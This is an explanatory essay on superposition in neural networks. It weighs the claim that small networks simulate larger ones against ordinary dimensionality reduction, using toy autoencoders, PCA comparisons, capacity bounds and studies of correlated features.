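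They concluded that superposition would probably not be optimal if inactive neurons used no compute. Their preliminary calculations supported this, although superposition became as good as dedicated neurons in the limit. They also predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition than ordinary ones.

The comparison makes simulation more plausible, because the larger network uses few of its neurons on any one input. When k features are active, only k of its n neurons contribute to the next layer. The comparison also undercuts Alexander's description of the larger network as "a more powerful AI", because an ordinary network with n neurons can have most of them active at once and could do things that a network with so few active neurons cannot.

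### Four things "simulate" could mean

In computer science, to simulate a system usually means to match every step it takes. A noisy simulation has to meet a looser standard. The four standards below run from weakest to strongest. Each includes the ones before it and needs a stated limit on the error.

In the weakest sense, one network simulates another if the two give nearly the same output for the same input, even if they compute it differently. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task used to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One method is to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the two results. Another is to code each object as 0 or 1, add up all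 four numbers and check whether the total is even. The two methods always give the same answer, but the second never compares the objects in a pair.

A stronger requirement is that some fixed decoder maps the small network's activation vector at a given layer to the larger network's activations, within the permitted error. Unfolding is one such map.

The requirement means little without a restriction on the decoder. Philosophers faced the same problem in asking what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Early accounts required only a mapping from physical states to computational ones. Hilary Putnam and John Searle replied that, with enough freedom in choosing the mapping, almost anything would implement almost any computation. Similarly, if a small network's first layer preserves its input, a powerful enough decoder could recover the input and run the larger network on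 it. Bricken and colleagues worried that the strongest decoding methods might recover features that the model cannot access, so they used a sparse autoencoder, whose decoding resembles a single layer of the model.

Matching intermediate steps requires a decoder at every layer. Let s be the small network's step from one layer to the next, S the corresponding step in the larger network, and D and D′ the decoders before and after. Then

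D′(s(h)) ≈ S(D(h)).

Taking a step in the small network and then decoding should give nearly the same result as decoding first and then taking the step in the larger network. A state map at one layer doesn't guarantee this. The small network could store a thousand features in one layer and use only forty of them in the next, while the larger network uses them all. The error limit must also account for errors passing from layer to layer, because small ones can add up to a large one by the end.

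The strongest of the four is matching responses to interventions. An intervention sets some part of a network to a chosen value and lets the rest run as usual. If we switch on one neuron in the larger network and make the corresponding change in the small one, the results should still match. The theory of causal abstraction makes this precise. Let τ be a map from the states of the small network L to the states of the larger network H, and let ω be a map from interventions on L to interventions on H. For every intervention i that ω covers, the exact version of the requirement is

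τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where Run gives the state of the whole network after the intervention.

Geiger and colleagues report that this approach worked on the task with two pairs. They trained a neural network on the task and looked for groups of neurons that represented "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", but found none. After rotating the activation space of a hidden layer, they found coordinates that did, and changing these coordinates affected the network's answers as the pair-comparing algorithm predicted.

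Researchers can also measure how closely a network matches a proposed algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) does this with interchange interventions. Researchers record the value of an intermediate variable while the network runs on one input, then insert that value into a run on another input. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the results. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the share of swaps that have equal effects as the degree to which the algorithm approximates the network, and counts 100% as exact. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that if the inserted value comes from the same input, the swap changes nothing and the score is just the accuracy of the outputs. Comparing outputs alone is therefore a special case of this test.

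The pentagon shows how a network can pass the weaker tests and fail this one. Suppose each of its five features is either on or off, and no two occur together in the data. A linear decoder followed by a ReLU can then recover the features perfectly on every input. If we take an input with feature 1 and insert feature 3 from another input, neurons 1 and 3 are both on in the five-neuron network. In the two-neuron network, the directions for features 1 and 3 add up to a vector along direction 2, so the same decoder outputs about 0.45 for feature 2 and zero for the rest.

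Causal abstraction is also hard to apply here because it normally relates a detailed system to a simpler description, while the simulation claim relates a small network to one with more neurons. Geiger and colleagues first allow a reversible change of coordinates, such as a rotation, and then assign a separate group of coordinates to each variable in the description. If that change must be linear, a layer of m neurons still has m coordinates afterwards, enough for at most m variables, so a layer with more than m neurons cannot be an exact abstraction of it. Applying the theory to superposition would require a version that lets variables share coordinates, tolerates errors and covers only sparse activations.

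### How much the 2022 paper claims

In their toy experiments, Elhage and colleagues treated the input and output layers as parts of the larger network and made only the layer between them smaller. The training loss therefore directly measured the difference between the small network's output and the larger network's, as a squared error weighted by the importance of each feature.

*Toy Models of Superposition* also claims that each neuron of the larger network corresponds to a direction in the smaller one. For the toy models, it calls the sparse structure the "ground truth" of the model and more than a useful interpretation. This claim was possible because the data had been built from known features. A year later, Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether language models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description, but they thought that finding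 similar features in different models was evidence for the first view.

The paper is more tentative about intermediate steps. Elhage and colleagues suggested that trained models can be thought of as doing "the same thing as" a much larger model, but their evidence came from networks with a single hidden layer and one simple function, absolute value. They list as open questions whether absolute value is representative and which kinds of computation a network can perform in superposition. They do not claim that the two networks would respond alike to interventions. They also set no limit on the error, so a network that "noisily" simulates a larger one could be anything from a faithful copy to a poor one.

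Without a limit on the error, it is also unclear why interference should count as error. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input. Strictly speaking, it implements a different algorithm with the exception built in. They suggest two reasons for attributing the simple algorithm to it anyway: something may treat the exception as a mistake and push toward correcting it, or the simple algorithm may be better for making predictions. The first reason applies to the toy models, because their training loss penalizes every departure from the larger network's output. A language model's loss penalizes only bad predictions of the next token and does not compare the model with a larger network. Calling its interference noise therefore has to be justified by the second reason, that a larger network without interference would be a simpler or more predictive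 account of what the model does.

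## The case for ordinary dimensionality reduction

The toy network of 2022 begins by taking a vector x of n feature values and computing

h = Wx,

where W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and column i is the direction of feature i. This is a linear map from many dimensions to few. Elhage and colleagues themselves call it a "down projection". They add that one could view the whole setup as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. Engineers have long used autoencoders to compress data without saying that the narrow layer simulates a wider one.

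Take the example that a reader of Scott Alexander's essay gave, of a network that packs 10,000-dimensional vectors into 500 dimensions. A matrix of this shape sends at least 9,500 independent directions to zero, so it can't preserve arbitrary vectors. But sparse vectors contain little information. If exactly 10 of 10,000 features are on, each with value 1, there are about 2.7 × 10³³ possible patterns, and 112 bits are enough to specify one. Five hundred activations at 16 bits each hold 8,000 bits. If every feature were instead on or off at random with equal probability, a pattern would take 10,000 bits and would not fit. (Whether a simple decoder can find the right pattern is a separate question.)

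On this view, superposition, like other compression, works because the data have structure. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call sparsity "key to this dimensionality reduction" and note that the JPEG image format relies on it too. They illustrate this by placing red, green and blue 120 degrees apart in a plane. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) then lands on the same point as a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue). Allowing at most two primaries in each color prevents such collisions but excludes salmon and white.

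Other recent work also analyzes superposition without assuming a larger network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains superposition as compression that lets a model store many rare features. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved upper and lower bounds on the toy model's reconstruction error, which are tight when features are very sparse. These bounds involve only the inputs, the weights and the activation function.

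The dimensionality-reduction account also relies on a hypothetical object, the feature vector x. In the toy model x is the actual input, but no layer of a language model receives a list of 10,000 feature values, because each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers. A defender can answer that x describes the input, not a machine, since whether a text is in French is a fact about the text. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) treats x this way, setting the hidden vector equal to a fixed matrix times a vector of features of the input. But the text alone doesn't determine which of its countless properties belong in x. That depends on what the network represents, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that it is still only a hypothesis that language models represent more features than they have dimensions.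 If that hypothesis is false, neither simulation of a larger network nor dimensionality reduction correctly describes what they do.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says superposition is just projection may mean that the encoder is a projection, that the whole phenomenon is a projection, or that the word "simulation" misleads lay readers.

In the toy model, the encoder is a projection by construction. ("Projection" here means any linear map to fewer dimensions, which is looser than the mathematical definition.) For trained networks, the claim that the encoder is a projection is the linear representation hypothesis. People who favor the simulation description can accept both claims, because a small network has to hold the larger one's activations in some form.

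The claim that all of superposition is a projection is much stronger. The better objection to it is that a projection describes a stored vector, not the functions that a layer computes. The ReLU in the decoder is not a serious objection, because many dimensionality reduction methods use nonlinear decoders, although principal component analysis, the standard linear method, does not.

The AND of two on-off features is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. If AND were a weighted sum of the two features plus a constant, its values on (1, 1) and (0, 0) would have the same total as its values on (1, 0) and (0, 1), because each feature is on once in each pair of inputs. But the totals are 1 and 0, so no linear map can compute AND, however many dimensions it has.

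Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, criticized earlier models of superposition for either involving "almost no computation" or doing part of it outside superposition. They constructed a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. One can still describe its output as the projection of a longer vector with an entry for each pair. But this describes only the activations before and after the layer and doesn't explain how it computes the ANDs. So the strong claim holds for layers that only store features. Whether it holds for trained networks in general depends on how much such computation they do.

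The word "simulation" could mislead lay readers even if small networks do simulate larger ones. The responses to Alexander's essay contain some evidence that it does. One person objected to the phrases "a more powerful AI" and "a bigger brain" because they led people to compare superposition to the way humans think better by writing things down. Another reader likened it to imagining someone wiser and more loving than oneself and trying to emulate that person. Neither comparison fits, because the hypothetical larger network has no features that the small one lacks. A handful of comments can't show how common such misreadings are, but they are a good reason to avoid the word "powerful".

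### The globe and the map

The reader who gave the figures of 10,000 and 500 dimensions also compared superposition to a flat map of the globe, which leaves out elevation.

A map that leaves out elevation is a poor comparison for superposition, because nobody can recover the elevation from such a map. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues discards information this way only when features are dense. Given five dense features of varying importance and two dimensions, it stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. Superposition appears when the features are sparser. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the model stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stores all five, as a pentagon.

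The problem is with the example, not with dimensionality reduction in general, which doesn't have to discard a coordinate. The same reader mentioned t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional data in a plane so that close neighbors stay close. A Johnson–Lindenstrauss random projection mixes all the coordinates together and doesn't need the points to be sparse.

### The lever

Another reader observed that most neurons, biological or artificial, seem to be polysemantic. This reader argued that if neurons normally represent several features, calling that the simulation of a larger network is like saying that a lever is "simulating a larger lever" because it moves something surprisingly heavy.

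How common a behavior is doesn't determine whether it is simulation. A games console that only ran another console's games would still be emulating that console. Polysemantic neurons also don't prove that a network uses superposition.

The lever does suggest, though, that a larger network is worth mentioning only if it explains something that the small network's own weights don't make plain. A lever with arms of 2 meters and 20 centimeters multiplies force by ten, and so does one with arms twice as long. We learn nothing about the shorter lever by thinking about the longer one, because the shorter one's arm lengths already explain its effect on a force.

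The lever argument is convincing for layers that only store features, because W and the decoder already describe such a layer completely and the simulated larger network explains nothing more. The argument is not yet convincing for layers that compute with features, because the larger network's virtual weights could reveal circuits that are hidden in the small network's own weights.

### Classification

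In the pentagon arrangement, five directions divide the plane into five sectors, and the network could be described as simply classifying each input by the sector that contains its activation vector. A reader asked why this should count as simulation rather than "merely classification", and gave the example of support vector machines, classifiers that may use many more dimensions than there are classes. By the same reasoning, such a support vector machine would be simulating a smaller machine. That consequence isn't absurd, since large computers often simulate small ones.

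Classification is a fair description of the pentagon if one feature is active at a time and only its identity matters. When several features are active, the network needs a separate answer for each, and often its value too. Even correct yes-or-no answers for every feature can be too little for the next layer to work with. Suppose that a decoder gives one reading for each of two features, and that each feature is present exactly when its reading is positive:

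| Reading for feature 1 | Reading for feature 2 | Features present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | both |
| 9 | 9 | both |
| −1 | 9 | only feature 2 |
| 9 | −1 | only feature 1 |

A classifier that checks the signs is always right, but no choice of weights lets a neuron in the next layer detect when both features are present by comparing a weighted sum of the readings with a threshold. The average of the last two rows is (4, 4), which lies on the line between (1, 1) and (9, 9). If the weighted sum is above the threshold at both of those points, it is also above the threshold at (4, 4), and so in at least one of the last two rows.

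The problem disappears if every reading is within 0.2 of its true value, 0 or 1. The two readings then add up to at least 1.6 when both features are present and at most 1.4 otherwise. Hänni and colleagues distinguish features that a network represents with such small error from features that are only linearly separable, meaning that a threshold on some weighted sum can tell whether the feature is present. They prove that the AND of two linearly separable features can remain linearly inseparable even after another layer of neurons.

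Later layers therefore need estimates with limited error, which classification doesn't guarantee. But estimating feature values isn't simulating a network either. The reply shows that "classification" is too weak a description, but it doesn't count against dimensionality reduction with a good decoder.

### Does the larger network need a larger network?

If networks benefit from packing in extra features, a network with 10,000 neurons would probably not use each neuron for a single feature. The reader who proposed the map speculated that such a network would instead represent something like 50,000 dimensions. The network with 500 neurons would then be simulating a network that was simulating a larger one, and so on without end, and no network in the series would be free of interference.

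The best reply is that the larger network has only the small network's features. Elhage and colleagues describe it as "representing the exact same features but with no interference". Those features determine the larger network's size, so the series of larger networks stops after one step. Training a network with 10,000 neurons would instead produce one with more features and a different larger counterpart.

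This reply makes it harder to say what the small network's features are. If trained networks of every size use superposition, Elhage and colleagues' definition of features as neurons of a sufficiently large network may never give a complete set. A defender then has to identify the features in some other way and build the larger network from them. The two networks would have the same features by definition, and the only substantive question left would be whether they compute the same things.

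Counting the larger network's neurons is also harder than it sounds. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count that uses a sparse autoencoder to extract features. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation of all features over a sample of inputs, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If five features have equal shares, F = 5, so a layer with two neurons has 2.5 effective features per neuron. In toy models, where the true value of F is known, the measured value had a correlation of 0.94 with it. The paper interprets F both as the number of "virtual neurons" that the network simulates and as the minimum number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference.

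That interpretation goes too far, because F measures how evenly activity is spread over the features, not the size of a particular network. Three features with ½, ¼ and ¼ of the activity give F ≈ 2.8, but no network has 2.8 neurons. If the three features can vary independently, a linear code needs three neurons to keep them from interfering. F is still a sensible measure of compression. The paper itself defines superposition as compression beyond the lossless limit, and its results do not depend on the idea of virtual neurons.

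### Older accounts of shared neurons

Neuroscientists described shared neurons long before anyone suggested that such neurons simulate a larger network. In a local code, each thing has its own neuron. The standard example, the "grandmother cell", began as a joke, according to Ivanitskiy and colleagues. A neuron famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many neurons represents each thing. A common kind is the population code, in which many neurons with broad, overlapping response ranges together encode a quantity such as the direction of a movement.

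*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses examples from a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe to separate two ideas in this tradition. Suppose on-off neurons have to represent 16 objects, four shapes in each of four colors. A local code uses 16 neurons. A compositional code uses eight, one for each shape and one for each color. A dense code uses only four, because four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 states.

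The local code can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time, while the dense code can represent only one object at a time. A group of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ states. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ states, so n can be no larger than m. If only one item occurs at a time, the neurons can represent 2ᵐ items, but reading them back requires a nonlinear decoder. Sparse features fall between these two cases. Most combinations of them never occur, so the network can use those combinations' states to represent more features. This explanation of superposition relies only on counting states and doesn't require the simulation hypothesis.

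Sparse coding, the technique that Arora and colleagues applied to word vectors, comes even closer to the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces it to 1996 work by Bruno Olshausen and David Field. Sparse autoencoders apply it to a network's activations and so invert the toy model's map from features to activations. Elhage and colleagues point out that neuroscientists usually apply the idea in the other direction, treating biological neurons as the large, sparse code for an input. Interpretability researchers instead look for a sparse code underlying the activations of artificial neurons.

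Vector-symbolic computing also operates on the compressed vectors. Each symbol is a long vector whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. To store a red triangle and a blue square, we multiply the vectors for "red" and "triangle" entry by entry, do the same for "blue" and "square", and add the two products. To find the shape of the red object, we multiply the sum by "red". Every entry of "red" times itself is 1, so the result is "triangle" plus a product of three unrelated vectors. That product is nearly orthogonal to every symbol, so "triangle" is the closest match. Adding the four vectors without multiplying them first would not work, because a blue triangle and a red square would give the same sum.

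In 1990, Paul Smolensky published an early scheme for binding symbols. Work on superposition still cites it, including *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026). *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that many existing ideas about compositional representations may hold clues for mechanistic interpretability.

Anthropic's researchers have acknowledged much of this earlier work. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) describes superposition as "arguably just taking these ideas seriously" in neural networks. The ideas are compressed sensing and the mathematics of overcomplete sets of vectors. The older traditions show that one can explain storage, and even some computation, without mentioning a larger network. But the designer of a vector-symbolic system chooses its operations and knows what they compute, while researchers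 studying a trained network have to discover what it computes. A description in terms of features and virtual weights might help them.

According to one hypothesis from neuroscience, a brain area computes with a sparse code and compresses the result only to send it to another area along a few nerve fibers. The fibers would carry a projection, and all the computation would happen elsewhere. If artificial networks worked the same way, dimensionality reduction would fully describe their narrow layers. Elhage and colleagues doubted that compressed codes are used only for communication, because their small networks learned to compute absolute values while the features were in superposition.

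## How superposition differs from principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard linear method of dimensionality reduction. Given many data points, each a list of n numbers, it finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. These directions are called the principal components, and keeping only the first m of them turns each point into a list of m numbers. For example, taller people tend to have longer arm spans, so a single number, roughly the sum of height and arm span, keeps most of the information in both.

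PCA gives the smallest mean squared error of any linear map into m dimensions followed by a linear map back. But it uses only the averages and covariances of the data, where a covariance measures how much two numbers vary together. Covariances contain almost no information about sparsity. If n independent features all become rarer, their variances all shrink by the same factor and the principal components stay the same. PCA therefore can't take advantage of sparsity, the property that makes superposition possible. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect of this difference by training two small networks, one linear and one with a ReLU at the end.

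### The toy autoencoder

Both networks receive a vector x of n feature values and compress it to m numbers, h = Wx. They then try to reconstruct x:

- linear network: x′ = WᵀWx + b
- ReLU network: x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Because the decoder uses the transpose of W, each network reads a feature along the same direction it uses to store that feature. The bias b contains one number per feature, which lets the network output the average value of any feature it doesn't store.

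The data are artificial. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The probability that a feature is active is p = 1 − S, its density. Training minimizes the squared error weighted by importance,

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

averaged over inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The linear network essentially performs PCA. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that a linear autoencoder trained on squared error finds the same m-dimensional subspace as PCA, though it may use different axes for that subspace. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) restates the result for a single dimension and notes that it holds for any data distribution.

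Elhage and colleagues trained a linear network and a ReLU network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the features were. The ReLU network did the same when features were dense. As they became sparser, it began to store extra features along overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. The most important features kept their own dimensions for longer, but at high sparsity they overlapped with others too. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way, as did one with five features and two dimensions, which stored two features, then four, then all five as sparsity increased.

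*Emergent phases of superposition* uses the same network but gives all features equal importance and varies how often they occur. The network can again store more than m features while dropping others.

### Why packing doesn't help a linear network

For independent features with average 0 and variance 1, the linear network's expected loss is

L = Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. Elhage and colleagues adapted this formula from earlier work on linear networks. The first sum penalizes the network for failing to store features, and the second penalizes interference. Because the inner products are squared, a negative overlap is as costly as a positive one.

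If a linear network has two dimensions for five equally important features, storing two perfectly and dropping three gives a loss of 3. Arranging all five as a pentagon of unit vectors eliminates the loss from dropped features but adds 7.5 from interference, the minimum possible for five unit vectors in a plane. Shortening the vectors reduces the interference but stores each feature less accurately. At the best length, √(2/5), the inaccuracy contributes 1.8 and the interference 1.2, so the total loss is 3, the same as when three features are dropped. A linear network can spread its two dimensions over five features, but doing so doesn't reduce the loss. If the features differ in importance, storing only the two most important ones gives the lowest loss.

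A ReLU changes the second sum. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the error on an inactive feature j becomes ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ + bⱼ)², which is zero whenever the overlap is negative. In the unit-length pentagon with no bias, this reduces the interference from 7.5 to about 0.95, because only the overlaps between neighbors are positive. A bias of −0.447, with the vectors lengthened so that ‖wᵢ‖² = 1.447, removes the remaining interference. The active feature then gives a reading of 1 and the others give 0. But the bias distorts smaller values, so a feature with value 0.5 gives a reading of only 0.28.

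These savings depend on many inputs having only one active feature. With five features that are each active 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and about 2% have more. When features are active more often, errors from simultaneously active features account for more of the loss, and packing helps less.

### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, the example from Shi and colleagues, the single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores two independent features, each on with probability p. The ReLU decoder has a mean squared error of p² on each feature, and its R² of 1 − p/(1 − p) approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

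The best linear decoder's score is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Let v = p(1 − p) be the variance of each feature. Since f₂ is independent of f₁, the covariance of f₁ and h is v, while the variance of h is 2v. Hence

R² = v²/(v × 2v) = ½.

The probability p cancels out, so sparsity makes no difference. Half of the variation in h comes from the other feature, and a linear decoder can't remove it. The ReLU decoder can, because the sign of h shows which feature is on.

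One could instead store the first feature exactly and always output 0 for the second. The total error is then p, compared with 2p² for storing both features and using the ReLU decoder. Storing both is better whenever p is below ½, and at p = 0.01 its error is 50 times smaller.

This comparison slightly favors packing because it outputs 0 for a dropped feature. As Shi and colleagues note, outputting the feature's average is better. This lowers the error from p to p(1 − p), and packing with the simple ReLU decoder then has the lower error only when p is below ⅓. But that decoder can be improved too, because both features might be on when h is 0, so a slightly positive estimate is better than 0. With the best bias and scale, packing again has the lower error for every p below ½.

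With a linear decoder, packing leaves an error of v/2 on each feature, for a total of p(1 − p). Storing one feature and outputting the average of the other gives the same total error. Similarly, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner found that with many features, the smallest loss a linear autoencoder could achieve was of the same order as the smallest loss without superposition.

### Phase changes

Elhage and colleagues also studied two features in one dimension with their own artificial data. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the density of both from 1 to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The second feature either got no weight, shared the dimension with the first or had it to itself. The boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp, and the team called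 them phase changes, by analogy with water freezing.

To explain the boundaries, *Toy Models of Superposition* compares the losses of three fixed choices of W. Let I be the second feature's importance, and suppose the network outputs the average value of any feature it drops.

| Weights | Result | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | drops the second feature | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| (0, 1) | drops the first feature | p/3 − p²/4 |
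| (1, −1) | stores both in opposite directions | (1 + I)p²/6 |

In the last row, the network makes an error only when both features are active. It then underestimates each feature by the smaller of the two values, and the square of this error averages 1/6.

Storing both features gives the lowest loss when I, the second feature's importance relative to the first, lies between 2p/(4 − 5p) and (4 − 5p)/(2p), where p is the density. This is possible only at densities below 4/7. At a density of 0.5, the second feature has to be between two thirds and one and a half times as important as the first. At 0.1, the range is from about 0.06 to 17.5 times. As I crosses the lower limit, the second feature's weight in the best of the three solutions jumps from 0 to −1. The loss is continuous there, but its slope jumps, which physicists call a first-order phase change.

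In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found that three solutions do not cover every case. Some of the best weights change gradually as sparsity changes, which explains why part of the experimental boundary looks blurred. He also found a "confused feature" solution when features are dense and both are important, in which both weights are close to 1/√2 and the two features are stored in the same direction. This is close to what PCA would do without first subtracting the averages, because the feature values are never negative and their shared average dominates the data.

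### Fractions of a dimension

With many equally important features, the arrangements are more varied. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received. For a feature with direction wᵢ, the fraction is

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. It is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all others, and smaller the more the feature overlaps with them. In a pentagon of unit vectors, for example, the squared overlaps with the other four features add up to 1.5, so the fraction is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5.

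The features clustered at a few values, which correspond to regular shapes:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Networks often combined several such shapes in subspaces at right angles to one another, so features in different shapes didn't interfere. Opposite pairs were the most persistent shape and remained the main arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. They have no positive overlaps, so a ReLU removes all the interference when only one feature is active.

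Unequal features distort the shapes. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon rarer, the other four moved toward it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer, the network stopped representing it and arranged the others as two opposite pairs. The researchers thought the regular geometry might be partly specific to their toy model.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls the same fraction a feature's capacity. It proves that the capacities of all features in a layer add up to at most m, so the features share a limited total. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that this total is close to m in trained toy models.

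The budget is really a limit on linear decoding. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, and take the R² of the best linear decoder for each one. These scores are the diagonal entries of a projection onto a subspace of at most m dimensions, and the diagonal entries of a projection add up to the dimension of its subspace. The scores therefore add up to at most m. Scherlis and colleagues show that a feature's capacity is the squared correlation between its value and the reading along its own direction. This can't exceed the best linear decoder's score, so the capacities also add up to at most m. (Fred Zhang, a graduate student at Berkeley, gave a related explanation in a comment on the 2022 paper, using what numerical analysts call leverage scores.)

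A linear decoder therefore cannot accurately read many more than m uncorrelated features from m dimensions. If each feature must score at least 0.9, the decoder can read at most 555 of them from a layer with 500 dimensions. A ReLU decoder has no such limit. Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of ½, which is also its best linear score, but the ReLU decoder scores 0.99 at p = 0.01. This ½ is a reasonable geometric measure of the feature's share of a dimension, but it greatly understates how well a network can recover the feature.

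### How sparsity changes the trade-off

Scherlis and colleagues were able to calculate the best division of capacity in a different network. Instead of reconstructing x, it has to output one number, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, by adding the squares of only m neurons and a bias. For independent features with average 0 and variance 1, and with the best bias, the expected loss is

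L = (κ − 1) Σ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩².

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. The loss has the same two parts as the linear autoencoder's, one for failing to store features and one for interference. When κ = 3, as in a normal distribution, both parts have a weight of 2, and the best solution is the same as PCA's, which gives the m most important features a dimension each and drops the rest. When κ is above 3, failing to store features has a larger weight than interference, so sharing dimensions can reduce the loss. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly around zero, the kurtosis is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6.

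Features therefore fall into three groups. Let λ be the constant that makes the capacities add up to m. A feature gets its own dimension if its importance is above λ, shares dimensions if it is between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, and gets no capacity if its importance is lower. At κ = 3 the middle range vanishes. At a density of 0.1, κ is 18 and the range runs from about 0.12λ to λ. A slight increase in capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature in this range, because otherwise the network could lower the loss by moving capacity from one feature to another.

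In this model the shared features form one large group in which many overlap at once, whereas in the autoencoder they form small, separate shapes. PCA misses superposition in both networks for the same reason. PCA depends only on variances and covariances, which are averages of squares and products, while the benefit of sharing in this model depends on an average of fourth powers.

### Correlated features

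So far the features have been independent. Real ones often aren't, and correlation is exactly what PCA exploits.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent three pairs of features in two dimensions. The features in a pair were always active together, though their values varied independently. PCA would replace such a pair, a and b, with its principal component (a + b)/√2 and discard the difference (a − b)/√2. This loses little when the pair is rarely active, because the sum then has about seven times the variance of the difference.

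At densities up to about 0.05, the network represented all six features in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As density rose, the pairs collapsed one by one into their principal components. One pair had collapsed at densities of about 0.05 to 0.15, two at about 0.15 to 0.2, and all three from about 0.25. Above 0.5, the solution was essentially PCA. Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies, with PCA better for correlated features and superposition better for sparse ones. In another experiment with correlated features, the network learned a PCA-like solution early in training and later replaced it with a better nonlinear one.

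Prieto and colleagues argued that PCA can itself be a form of superposition. Suppose two features always have the same value f, and a network stores both in one dimension with weights of 1/√2. The reading for either feature is ½f + ½f = f. Half of this is interference from the other feature, which Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference because it brings the reading up to the correct value. They call a feature's superposition linear if a linear decoder can recover the feature accurately enough, and nonlinear if only a nonlinear decoder can.

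The limit on linear decoders holds only for uncorrelated features. If n correlated features vary only within an m-dimensional subspace, PCA recovers all of them perfectly, even when n is much larger than m. Both conditions for superposition can then hold without nonlinearity or sparsity. But m independent numbers determine the values of all n features, so calling this the simulation of a larger network would add very little.

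To see when each strategy appears, Prieto and colleagues trained linear and ReLU autoencoders on 12 features correlated in a cycle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, both networks arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, the ReLU network arranged them in opposite pairs instead. Six dimensions are just enough to give each of the six pairs its own dimension. With 12 dimensions, both networks gave every feature its own dimension.

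They then used real text, with each input recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. The ReLU networks placed the months roughly in a circle, and a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98, although no two months were orthogonal. "Christmas" lay near the months and seasons it occurs with, so "December" helped reconstruct it.

The network used both mechanisms for many words. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages, related words such as the band members' surnames raised the R² for "Beatles" above 0.5, and the context improved its reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. The ReLU and a negative bias kept the network from outputting "Beatles" when only the related words were present.

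Prieto and colleagues counted the words in each kind of superposition in a network with 800 dimensions, using a lenient R² threshold of 0.5. They found 522 words in linear superposition, fewer than the number of dimensions and all among the most frequent words, and 4,073 in nonlinear superposition. Most of the words in superposition therefore needed the nonlinear decoder, even though words in real text are correlated. More than half of the 10,000 words were in neither group, presumably because the network did not reconstruct them well enough.

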